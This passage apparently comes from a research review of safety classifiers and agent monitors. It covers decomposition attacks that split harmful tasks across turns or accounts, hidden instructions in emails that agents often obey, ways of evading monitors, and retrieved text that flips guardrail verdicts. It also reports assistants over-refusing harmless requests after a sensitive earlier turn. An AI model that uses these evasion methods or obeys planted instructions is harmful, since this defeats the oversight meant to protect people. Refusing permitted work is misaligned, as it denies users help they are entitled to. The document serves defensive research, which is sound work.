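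*q*₁ ∪ … ∪ *q*ₖ ⊨ *h*, and *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i*.

The first part means that the requests together are enough to accomplish the goal, and the second means that no single request is enough. The definition still applies if the user mixes in any number of irrelevant requests. It assumes a plan, however, whereas emotional dependence can grow over months of chat without anyone intending it.

A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into requests that each fall short of the goal, though some may still look alarming. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition. They count a task only if the AI service refuses it when asked directly, the attacker's own model can't do it unaided, and a classifier reading each request alone should allow every one. A classifier that scores requests in isolation can't catch such a task without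 also blocking requests it should allow. The Oxford benchmark of Pramod and colleagues includes easier cases, which affects how to interpret its results.

### The Oxford benchmark

The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as web search and email. It has four parts:

- 582 harmful tasks, each split into 3 to 13 requests, and 583 harmless tasks of the same shape, which serve as controls.
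- 582 versions of the harmful tasks with harmless requests mixed in.
- 1,644 conversations that begin like the harmful ones but end with the assistant refusing.
- 2,828 conversations in which something the agent reads, such as an email, contains malicious instructions. The agent obeys them in about two-thirds of these.

The split requests came from an earlier collection. The language model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and made up the results of the agent's tool calls.

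Pramod and colleagues measure both whether and when a monitor flags a harmful conversation, while most tests measure only whether it does. Their "harm window" opens at the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes when the agent takes the step that accomplishes the overall goal. Searching public sources or writing a draft that nobody sends doesn't open the window. For the split tasks, the median window is 10 messages long. If a window runs from message 20 to message 29, a first flag at message 12 is too early, and one at message 31 is too late to prevent the harm.

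Each monitor rates suspicion from 1 to 10 as the conversation unfolds and flags the conversation the first time its score reaches a threshold. The researchers allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless controls. The table shows the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor.

| What the monitor judges | Split tasks caught | First flag in the window | In the window, threshold set in advance | Flagged although the assistant refused |
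|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current assistant message, read alone | 78% | 33% | 33% | 28% |
| The whole conversation | 96% | 17% | 4% | 95% |
| The assistant's current action, with the conversation as background | 94% | 43% | 21% | 47% |
| Quotations that another call to the model picked out | 93% | 50% | 38% | 38% |

The 78% in the first row shows that most of these tasks include at least one step that looks bad by itself. But split requests can be much harder to detect. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that its split requests stayed hidden from detectors that read one prompt at a time.

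### Why more context brought earlier flags

A monitor that reads one message at a time can flag a task only if a step looks suspicious on its own, and in about a fifth of the tasks it found no such step. A monitor that reads the whole conversation catches more of the tasks because it can infer the goal of a series of steps. This also means it may flag the preparation before the agent has done anything harmful.

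Much of the poor timing arises because the whole-conversation monitor scores every message, including the user's, while the window always opens on a message from the assistant. The monitor often flagged the request immediately before the window and received no credit, although few operators would object to stopping a harmful step one message early. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores on the assistant's messages, the share of first flags in the window rose from 17% to 41%.

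Pramod and colleagues also read 21 flags, from three monitors, that had come more than one message too early. Eighteen were on preparation, such as research or drafting. Two were on already harmful steps, which means the label was late, and one was a mistake. They therefore regard the timing figures as a lower bound on detection.

Flagging preparation is less useful the more often innocent people do the same things. The harmless controls partly test this, because many open with nearly the same request as their harmful counterparts. But an operator who stops an agent at the research stage will have weaker grounds than one who waits, and will find the decision harder to explain to the user.

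### Judging what the agent does

The monitor in the third row of the table also reads the whole conversation but is instructed to rate only the assistant's current action, a format similar to Llama Guard 4's. It caught 94% of the split tasks, almost as many as the monitor that judged everything, and 43% of its first flags fell in the window.

Judging the agent's action instead of the whole conversation made a far bigger difference for malicious instructions hidden in an email or a web page. Every transcript in that part of the benchmark contains such instructions, but in the harmless ones the agent ignores them. A monitor that judges the whole conversation finds something malicious in both kinds, and its AUC for telling them apart was 0.52, barely better than chance. Judging the agent's action raised the AUC to 0.985.

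The action-judging monitor's advantage in timing is less secure for the split tasks. The researchers chose the thresholds behind the 33%, 17% and 43% after seeing the test results, picking whichever gave each monitor its best timing. When they instead set the thresholds beforehand, using 58 other harmless conversations, the action-judging monitor put 21% of its first flags in the window, a smaller share than the monitor that read one message. It also flagged 13% of the harmless controls, which exceeded the cap. With a different model, Qwen3.6, as the monitor, judging actions stayed slightly ahead, at 40% to 36%. Judging actions clearly improves on judging the whole conversation, but it may not improve on the timing of a monitor that reads one message at a time.

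Ready-made classifiers did reasonably well on these tasks. Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of the split tasks with no harmless requests mixed in, or 89% when the researchers replaced its list of harms with their own. Qwen3Guard caught 69%. Mixing in harmless requests lowered the recall of the monitors running on Gemma by only one to five percentage points.

Pramod and colleagues also had a language model try to disguise 40 of the conversations that the action-judging monitor had caught. It got five attempts at each, with feedback on why the last one had failed, and succeeded once. But the model could reword only what the agent said about its actions, not the actions themselves or the user's requests. A real attacker could change all of these, so the researchers don't treat the benchmark as evidence of robustness against a determined adversary.

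### Conversations in which the assistant refused

For the last column of the table, the researchers copied harmful conversations up to the first harmful step and then had the assistant refuse. The whole-conversation monitor still flagged 95% of them. It gave the refusals an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10, presumably because naming the suspected scheme makes the user's intentions clearer. The action-judging monitor rated the refusals as harmless, but it had already flagged 47% of the conversations during the preparatory steps.

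Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent never did anything harmful. An operator who uses the monitor to stop harmful actions gains nothing from these flags and loses time reviewing them. But an operator deciding whether to suspend an account may want to know that the user tried to get the agent to do something harmful, and for that purpose the flags are correct.

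All these figures come from simulated agents, with one model, Gemma, writing every reply and tool result. Gemma could also see the user's overall goal as it wrote, and sometimes acted on that goal before the requests called for it. This might make the simulated agents easier for a monitor to catch than a real agent that doesn't know the user's goal. Another model decided where each harm window opens, and a model from a different company chose the same message in 27 of the 40 conversations it labelled. Nine other models gave similar results as monitors, so the broad pattern is probably not specific to Gemma's judgement, but they all read the same artificial conversations.

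### A hundred harmful conversations in a million

Half of the split-task conversations in the benchmark's main set are harmful. The share is likely to be tiny in ordinary traffic, so a flagged conversation there is less likely to be harmful.

Suppose an operator handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. At the benchmark's rates, the monitor that reads one message catches 78 of them, and the one that reads the whole conversation catches 96. If each also flags 10% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, it raises about 100,000 false alarms. Roughly one flag in 1,300 is correct for the first monitor, and one in 1,000 for the second. At two minutes per flag, reviewing either monitor's flags would take more than 3,300 hours.

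The extra 18 catches are valuable if each prevents a serious crime, but they hardly affect the reviewers' work. For half the flags to be correct, the better monitor could raise only 96 false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, which is a thousandth of the rate the benchmark allowed. Raising the monitors' thresholds couldn't get them close to this. Pramod and colleagues tried capping the false-positive rate at 2% for three main monitors running on Gemma, each tested on split tasks and on hidden instructions. In five of the six cases, no threshold met the cap because too many harmless conversations had received the highest possible score.

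A second check would help. Suppose a slower classifier rereads every flagged conversation, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the rest. That leaves 86 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about one in 13 of the remaining flags is correct. Anthropic's two-stage system, which flagged 0.05% of all traffic, suggests that low flagging rates are possible, though it covers a much narrower range of harms.

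### Keeping a running score

Rereading a growing conversation after every message takes time and money. A safety system can instead keep a short record of risk and update it at each turn. In July 2026, Mishra and colleagues, who built the benchmark of eight-message conversations with matching harmless ones, proposed such a method, called Conversational Risk Accumulation. Its record depends on how turns relate to one another, so it avoids the formal limit on combining isolated scores.

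The record tracks how far the conversation has drifted from its opening subject, how much the assistant has revealed about each person, organisation or place, and whether the assistant's refusal rate has fallen over the last six turns, which may mean that the user is wearing it down. The basic version combines these three measures in a weighted sum, with weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 respectively.

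The second part treats disclosures as more dangerous in combination. If all the details on a list are equally sensitive and the assistant has revealed a fraction *a* of them, the score is *a*³. Suppose the blogger's list has four entries: her town, her job, the year she qualified and her children. Revealing two of them gives a score of 0.125, whereas a plain sum would give 0.5. Revealing three gives 0.42, and revealing all four gives 1.

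The idea is sensible, but the basic score performed badly, with an AUC of only 0.598 on 240 test conversations. A threshold meant to catch 90% of the harmful conversations flagged 67% of the harmless ones. This was partly because the harmless conversations about people dealt with public figures such as Marie Curie and contained many names and places, so the disclosure measure often ranked them above the harmful ones.

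Mishra and colleagues then trained a small neural network on the three measures and a few other features. Its AUC was 0.993 but fell to 0.829 when they rephrased the benchmark's sentences, so it had partly learned the original wording. A version trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 on both the original and the rephrased sentences.

Neither network could recognise split tasks without training on them. After training on four other kinds of attack, they had AUCs of 0.34 and 0.26 on split tasks, so they usually ranked a harmless conversation as more dangerous than a harmful one. On a set of attacks that the researchers describe as written by people, the first network ranked conversations well (AUC 0.919), but it caught only 21% of the attacks at the threshold the researchers had set on artificial data.

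GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, read the same 240 test conversations in full and separated them perfectly. Mishra and colleagues consider this too slow and costly for routine use, at one to three seconds and about $0.0003 per conversation. The delay is a fair objection if users have to wait for the verdict. The cost seems less of a problem, at $300 for a million conversations, or at most $2,400 if the model rereads each conversation after every one of its eight user messages.

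### An assistant that examines the dialogue first

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) puts the check inside the assistant model. Before each answer, the assistant rereads the dialogue and lists any signs of manipulation, such as an appeal to authority or gradual escalation. It then writes the best case for an innocent reading and the best case for a hostile one, and scores each from 1 to 10. It uses these to derive a risk score of 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers fully, answers cautiously or declines.

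The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to do this, using 4,000 attack dialogues, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. The training penalised underestimating the risk by one point twice as heavily as overestimating it by one. Across seven automated attack methods, the average success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%, compared with 31.4% under the best rival defence. TRACE also did fairly well against two methods absent from its training, which succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time.

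It achieved this without refusing much more. The trained model complied fully with 93.3% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 93.0% for the original model and 53.1% for the best rival. These requests were single prompts, so the results don't show how TRACE treats someone, such as a crime novelist, who discusses a sensitive subject for twenty turns.

TRACE's success rates are also not directly comparable with the Oxford results, because most of the seven methods coax a model step by step towards an answer it should refuse. Those conversations eventually contain a harmful reply, which may never appear when a task is truly decomposed. Splitting a task is one of the 11 signs of manipulation on TRACE's list, but Miah and colleagues don't report separately how well the model recognises it.

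### Several conversations, several accounts

All of these designs fail if the pieces are in different conversations. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful tasks that were already divided into steps. The steps were either all in one prompt, spread over one conversation, or each in a new conversation. An attempt counted as a success if it produced at least half of what the task required. The success rate was 18.7% with one prompt, 26% with one conversation and 37.4% with separate conversations, and refusals made up a smaller share of the failures as the steps spread out. Two of the models showed no meaningful increase in success.

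Isak and Dressman propose keeping a list of the potentially dangerous things each user has obtained. An expert lists the components of each kind of attack in advance. If an attack has four components, a user who obtains the first in March and the third in June has the records 1000 and 0010, which combine to 1010, or two out of four. The system flags the user when the fraction obtained passes a chosen threshold. Harmless conversations don't change this fraction, whereas they would lower an average taken across conversations.

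The record also never shrinks, so the chance of a false alarm can only grow with time. A chemistry teacher who has used the same account for five years may collect unrelated entries. And the list can't cover an attack that its writers didn't think of.

Developers' reports suggest that attackers do spread their work out. According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026), Anthropic described a 2025 operation in which attackers divided hacking into small tasks that looked like ordinary defensive work. Anthropic identified the misuse later by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Reports from OpenAI and Google also describe misuse spread over several accounts. These reports cover only the cases a company noticed, so they can't show how many it missed.

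Tracking each user doesn't help when one person has many accounts, so Brown and colleagues group conversations by content, regardless of who sent them. When a group accumulates enough mildly suspicious conversations, a language model reviews the most suspicious ones together. In simulated traffic, this method caught spread-out attacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor, with almost no delay for about 99% of requests. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. Their main experiments had 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, far fewer than the 10,000 in the example above.

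Any such grouping has limits. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a dangerous set. One person may control all three and combine the answers, or three strangers may each want one piece for their own work. Sun and colleagues point out that the requests can be identical in both situations, so analysing the requests alone cannot tell them apart. The US Army said it would have noticed someone collecting its readiness ratings one unit at a time, but it could hardly have said the same if the requests had come from 168 people with no visible connection.

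The same problem arises when someone gets the pieces from different companies. Each company has only its own part of the record, and the companies would have to share their users' conversations with one another to assemble all of it.

### What tracking users costs them

A service could connect accounts by finding out who owns them. It could demand identity documents or make new accounts expensive, but this would shut out people who lack documents or money, and those with good reasons to stay anonymous. To find 100 dangerous users among a million, it would also have to identify and keep records on the other 999,900.

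Those records can also cause harm. *CanaryBench* (2026) deals with summaries of large groups of conversations, which operators can use to study how people use a chatbot and to find misuse. If a summary about the side effects of anxiety medication accidentally includes somebody's email address, anyone who recognises the address learns something about that person's health. An employer or insurer could use this to discriminate, and a criminal could use it to write a convincing scam. People who worry about this may avoid asking a chatbot for help with sensitive problems.

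A list like Isak and Dressman's contains much less than a full transcript, but an entry listing a named person as having obtained two of the four parts of a weapon would be damaging if it leaked, and it might be wrong. Deleting records after a month would limit the damage, but it would also have erased the March entry before the June one arrived.

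## When added text misleads the classifier

Most remedies for split tasks give a classifier more text. The added text can reveal harm that no single message shows, but it can also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one, even when the text is unrelated to the request.

### Two rates of changed verdicts

A good classifier changes its verdict when the context changes the harm, but not otherwise. These goals are in tension because a classifier that relies more on surrounding text is also more likely to be affected by irrelevant text.

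One can measure both by showing a classifier the same message in two contexts and counting how often the verdict changes. Let *f*(*m*, *c*) be the verdict on message *m* in context *c*, where *c* may be empty.

- Responsiveness is the share of pairs with *f*(*m*, *c*₁) ≠ *f*(*m*, *c*₂) among those where the correct label differs between the two contexts. It should be high.
- Instability is the same share among pairs where the correct label stays the same. It should be low.

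Comparing a classifier's verdicts on "How much would be enough?" after the pasta and after the threat to the colleague tests for responsiveness, while comparing its verdicts after the pasta with and without a remark about the weather tests for instability.

Neither rate alone measures quality. A classifier that ignores context has an ideal instability of 0% but also a responsiveness of 0%, while one that changes its verdict on every pair scores 100% on both. Even ideal scores on both rates don't show that the verdicts are correct. A flawless classifier with all its verdicts reversed would still change them exactly when it should, but it would be wrong every time, clearing the poisoner and blocking the cook. Researchers therefore also need to know how many changes go from right to wrong.

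*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) applies a similar pair of tests to the written policy that a safety judge receives. The verdicts should stay the same when the policy is reworded and change when it is made more lenient. The paper points out that a judge that ignored the policy would trivially pass the rewording test.

Language models can give different answers to identical input, even at settings meant to prevent it, so each judge was run several times on the same input. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts when the policy's wording changed, but two runs on identical input disagreed 6.8% of the time. The rewording itself therefore accounted for changes in only about 1% of verdicts. Without correcting for the variation between identical runs, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable of the four main judges.

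### Wikipedia passages in the prompt

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and paste what they find into the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A safety classifier that reads the resulting prompt also reads the documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how these documents affect the classifier's verdicts.

They took 6,795 harmful requests from seven public collections and retrieved five passages from English Wikipedia for each. Five classifiers (Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B) judged every request with and without the passages. The classifiers then judged 54,179 replies, with and without the passages attached to the request. A harmless encyclopedia passage doesn't make a harmful request acceptable, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

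| | Verdicts on requests | Verdicts on replies |
|---|---|---|
| Changed, on average | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five classifiers | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Changes from right to wrong | 72% | 64% of 150 checked by hand |

The passages raised the classifiers' miss rate on harmful requests by an average of 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on requests, where about nine in ten of its changed verdicts went from right to wrong, but it was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on replies. Operators can't assume that a classifier that is stable on one will be stable on the other.

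She and colleagues don't report running the classifiers more than once on the same input, so some of the changes may be random. But random changes should go from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong. Since 28% of the changes on requests were corrections, randomness could explain at most about twice that share, or 56%, and the passages must have caused the rest.

For most classifiers, one retrieved passage changed nearly as many verdicts as ten did. For Llama Guard 4, though, the share of changes that went from right to wrong rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten. The passages' relevance mattered somewhat. When She and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with random ones, four of the five classifiers changed their verdicts on replies less often, by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. On requests, random passages caused fewer changes in three classifiers and more in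 the other two. A different search method reduced the number of changed verdicts, but many remained.

The researchers also tested 1,569 harmless requests that look suspicious. About 14% of the verdicts changed, and this time two-thirds of the changes were corrections. Both results would follow if encyclopedia text shifts verdicts on requests towards "safe", causing misses among harmful requests and removing false alarms among harmless ones. An operator could partly offset such a shift by lowering the threshold for flagging prompts that contain documents, but this wouldn't help with changes from safe to unsafe. Verdicts on replies showed no clear shift. Of the 200 changed reply verdicts that the researchers inspected, 46.5% went from safe to unsafe.

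Neither remedy tested worked well. Having gpt-oss-120B reason longer cut its verdict changes by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on replies. The smaller gpt-oss model often ran out of tokens while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. Instructing the classifiers to ignore retrieved passages reduced verdict changes on replies for all five classifiers and on requests for three. But for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes on requests went from right to wrong.

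Earlier turns can have a similar, smaller effect inside an assistant model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) used a model's internal activations to detect requests it should refuse. The detector responded to 93.0% of harmful requests when they appeared alone and 89.5% when they followed a harmless question and answer on the same topic.

### Explanations of unfamiliar terms

Added text can also correct a classifier that lacks some piece of knowledge. Alloula and colleagues added notes on recent slang and events to 194 English prompts, each built around a term or event from after July 2024, and the notes raised F1 by 0.06. For instance, "Learn Chinese" has become a taunt aimed at athletes who play badly, implying they may soon have to play in China.

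Such a note doesn't change what the user asked for, so a changed verdict would count as instability by the definition above, even though the note's purpose is to correct mistaken verdicts. Alloula and colleagues therefore report F1 alongside the share of verdicts that changed.

The benefit varied a lot between judges, with F1 rising by 0.09 for gpt-oss-20B and falling slightly for Qwen3. Notes on regional terms brought no consistent gain on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, where verdicts changed about half as often as on the English prompts. In both collections, verdicts changed more often on prompts with rarer words. That supports the researchers' view that notes matter mainly where a judge has little knowledge, although a word's rarity is a crude measure of that knowledge. "Learn Chinese" consists of two common words, and adding the note changed no judge's verdict.

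The researchers then shuffled the notes, so that each prompt came with an explanation of something else. This hardly affected the judges' F1.

Changing the definition of safety changed the judges' verdicts much less than it should have. Under one new definition, every mention of self-harm was safe and every mention of sex was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information about the listed subjects was unsafe. On the multilingual prompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, although the new definitions required changes to more than 15%. They were about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one, which suggests that they were relying on their training.

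When Alloula and colleagues removed the word "safety" and asked the judges to sort the prompts into category 1 or category 2 under the same rules, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the rules.

Weng and colleagues found much larger changes when they switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, with judges changing between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. But both policies covered the same categories of harm and differed only in how serious a violation had to be to count as unsafe, and the researchers deliberately included many borderline cases. Judges may adjust more readily to a new threshold than to the removal of a familiar category of harm.

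### Irrelevant passages and irrelevant notes

She et al. found that even random passages changed verdicts, while Alloula et al. describe their judges as robust to irrelevant text. The choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies tested Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-20B. The tests differed in several other ways.

| | She and colleagues | Alloula and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
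| Irrelevant text | Five passages of at least 1,000 characters each | A short note |
| Position | Inside the user's message, before the request | After the conversation |
| Requests | All harmful in the test with random passages | Harmful and harmless |
| Main measure of its effect | Changed verdicts | F1 |

The choice of measure matters most, because F1 can stay the same while many verdicts change. Suppose a judge catches 80 of 100 harmful prompts. After someone adds irrelevant text, it misses ten that it used to catch and catches ten that it used to miss. Twenty verdicts have changed, but F1 is the same. Alloula and colleagues report that judges kept their verdicts on more than 70% of the multilingual prompts when given relevant or irrelevant notes. There could therefore have been as many changes as She and colleagues found, or more.

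The mix of requests could also hide an effect. If added text shifts verdicts towards "safe", every changed verdict is an error when all the requests are harmful. In a mixed collection, the shift also removes some false alarms, which raises F1 and offsets part of the loss.

Position probably matters too. In the test with Wikipedia passages, the message being judged was mostly encyclopedia text, with the harmful request at the end. A separate note is easier to tell apart from the message. But telling the classifiers to ignore the passages helped only a little, so position can't be the whole explanation. Neither team tested its effect by giving the two shared classifiers both kinds of text in both positions and counting the changed verdicts.

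Irrelevant text may shift verdicts toward safe or unsafe depending on its content. Weng and colleagues added version numbers and notes about review committees to a safety policy, and 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. They suggest the official-looking details made the policy seem stricter.

### Caution left over from an earlier turn

In AWS's example, a customer who had asked about bananas could no longer book a flight. An assistant model can make the same kind of mistake by refusing harmless requests because an earlier turn was sensitive. Few researchers have measured this directly, and their results are hard to interpret.

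Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models a mild question asking for a critical opinion about a kind of institution. In one condition, the question followed an extreme request on a different subject, which the models usually refused. Five models then answered the mild question 12 to 31 percentage points less often than when asked it directly. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 answered it 17 and 11 points more often, respectively.

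Such a drop can occur without a refusal. After a harmless factual question, which the model was expected to answer, all nine models answered the opinion question less often. Claude Haiku 4.5's answer rate fell from 29.8% to 0.3%. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the refusal, because the harmless opening was always on the same subject as the later question and the refused request was on a different one. Jordan notes that the experiment had no harmless opening on an unrelated subject.

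*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) presents 30 scenarios, such as a language lesson or a magical world, each with 20 prompts that are acceptable in that context. DeepSeek-R1, the most compliant of the four older models tested, fully answered 70% of the prompts over the first five turns but only 56% over all 20, which implies about 51% for turns six to twenty.

Some of the extra refusals may have come from too little context, rather than from the sensitive prompts making the model more cautious. The researchers supplied the scenario only at the first turn. After that, the model received the newest prompt and up to four of its own recent replies, so the text that made the prompts acceptable gradually disappeared. A request to translate "How can I buy weapons on the dark web?" is harmless in a German lesson, but the question alone is not obviously harmless.

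A cleaner test changes only one earlier fact. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) does this with 60 everyday conversations in which the danger is an accident. In one, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the user has said earlier that the vehicle is 2.26 metres high in one version and 2.00 metres in the other. The last request is the same in both. The table shows how often each assistant supported the user's plan.

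| Model | Danger present | Danger removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% |

All four responded strongly to the changed fact. They also failed to support a safe plan 15% to 29% of the time, although some of those replies may have been reasonable requests for clarification. Claude Opus 5.5, which classified the replies, was also one of the models tested. Deng and colleagues tested assistants, not safety classifiers, and their users had no bad intentions, but the same method would work for a classifier. One could edit the opening message about the neighbours' cash or the sleeping baby while keeping the question about the window the same.

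### The case for isolated scoring

Developers disagree about whether checking only the latest message is a feature, as in Strands Agents, or a fault, as abhisekmazumdar reported.

The best argument for isolated scoring is its stability, since earlier turns cannot change the verdict. Suppose context changes the correct label for 5% of messages, roughly the share of human labels that changed in two of the comment studies, and isolated scoring gets only those messages wrong. A classifier that reads the conversation and corrects 80% of these errors gains 0.05 × 0.80, or 4 percentage points of accuracy. If it also gets 5% of the other messages wrong, it loses 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75 points, and is less accurate overall. To be more accurate than isolated scoring, it would have to get fewer than about 4.2% of the other messages wrong.

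This calculation treats every error as equally serious, which few operators would accept. Missing the man with the coffee is worse than blocking a question about salt, and people who want to evade a filter can make their messages depend on context far more than 5% of the time. Isolated scoring also wouldn't have prevented the errors that She and colleagues found if the passages had been pasted into the message. An operator can keep retrieved documents out of the classifier's input and still include the user's earlier turns.

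Isolated scoring also takes less compute. In a conversation of 20 messages with 200 tokens each, scoring each message alone processes 4,000 tokens in total, while rereading the whole history at each message processes 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 42,000. But a classifier that reads only the latest four messages would process at most 16,000, and software can often reuse its work on earlier text. A low-compute first check can also avoid most of the computation needed to read both sides of an exchange, as Anthropic's two-stage system showed.

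An isolated verdict is also easier to audit. A reviewer needs only one message to reproduce it, and the operator can keep less of the user's conversation, which is better for privacy. With a long history, it may be unclear which turn led to the flag. The reviewer can investigate by removing one earlier turn at a time and rerunning the classifier, if the operator saved the classifier's exact input. This takes more work, but reproducing the score for "How much would be enough?" on its own doesn't help a reviewer decide whether the user did anything wrong.

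A classifier that doesn't read earlier turns can't be misled by a cover story in them. For example, someone who wants a phishing email may first claim to train security staff. Scoring requests in isolation only partly prevents this deception, because the user can put the same claim in the request itself. It also lets users hide incriminating details in the earlier turns.

An operator could flag a message if either an isolated or a contextual classifier flags it, so that context can add flags but never remove them. A cover story in an earlier turn then couldn't clear a request that looks harmful alone, and the contextual classifier could still catch the poisoner. The combination catches at least as many harmful messages as either classifier alone. If their false-positive rates are 2% and 1%, the combined rate is between 2% and 3%.

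The rule burdens people whose innocent explanation is in an earlier turn, such as the Linux user who asks how to kill the children without killing the parent. An operator might therefore apply the rule only to subjects such as biological weapons, where one missed request could do enormous harm, and let context clear messages on other subjects.
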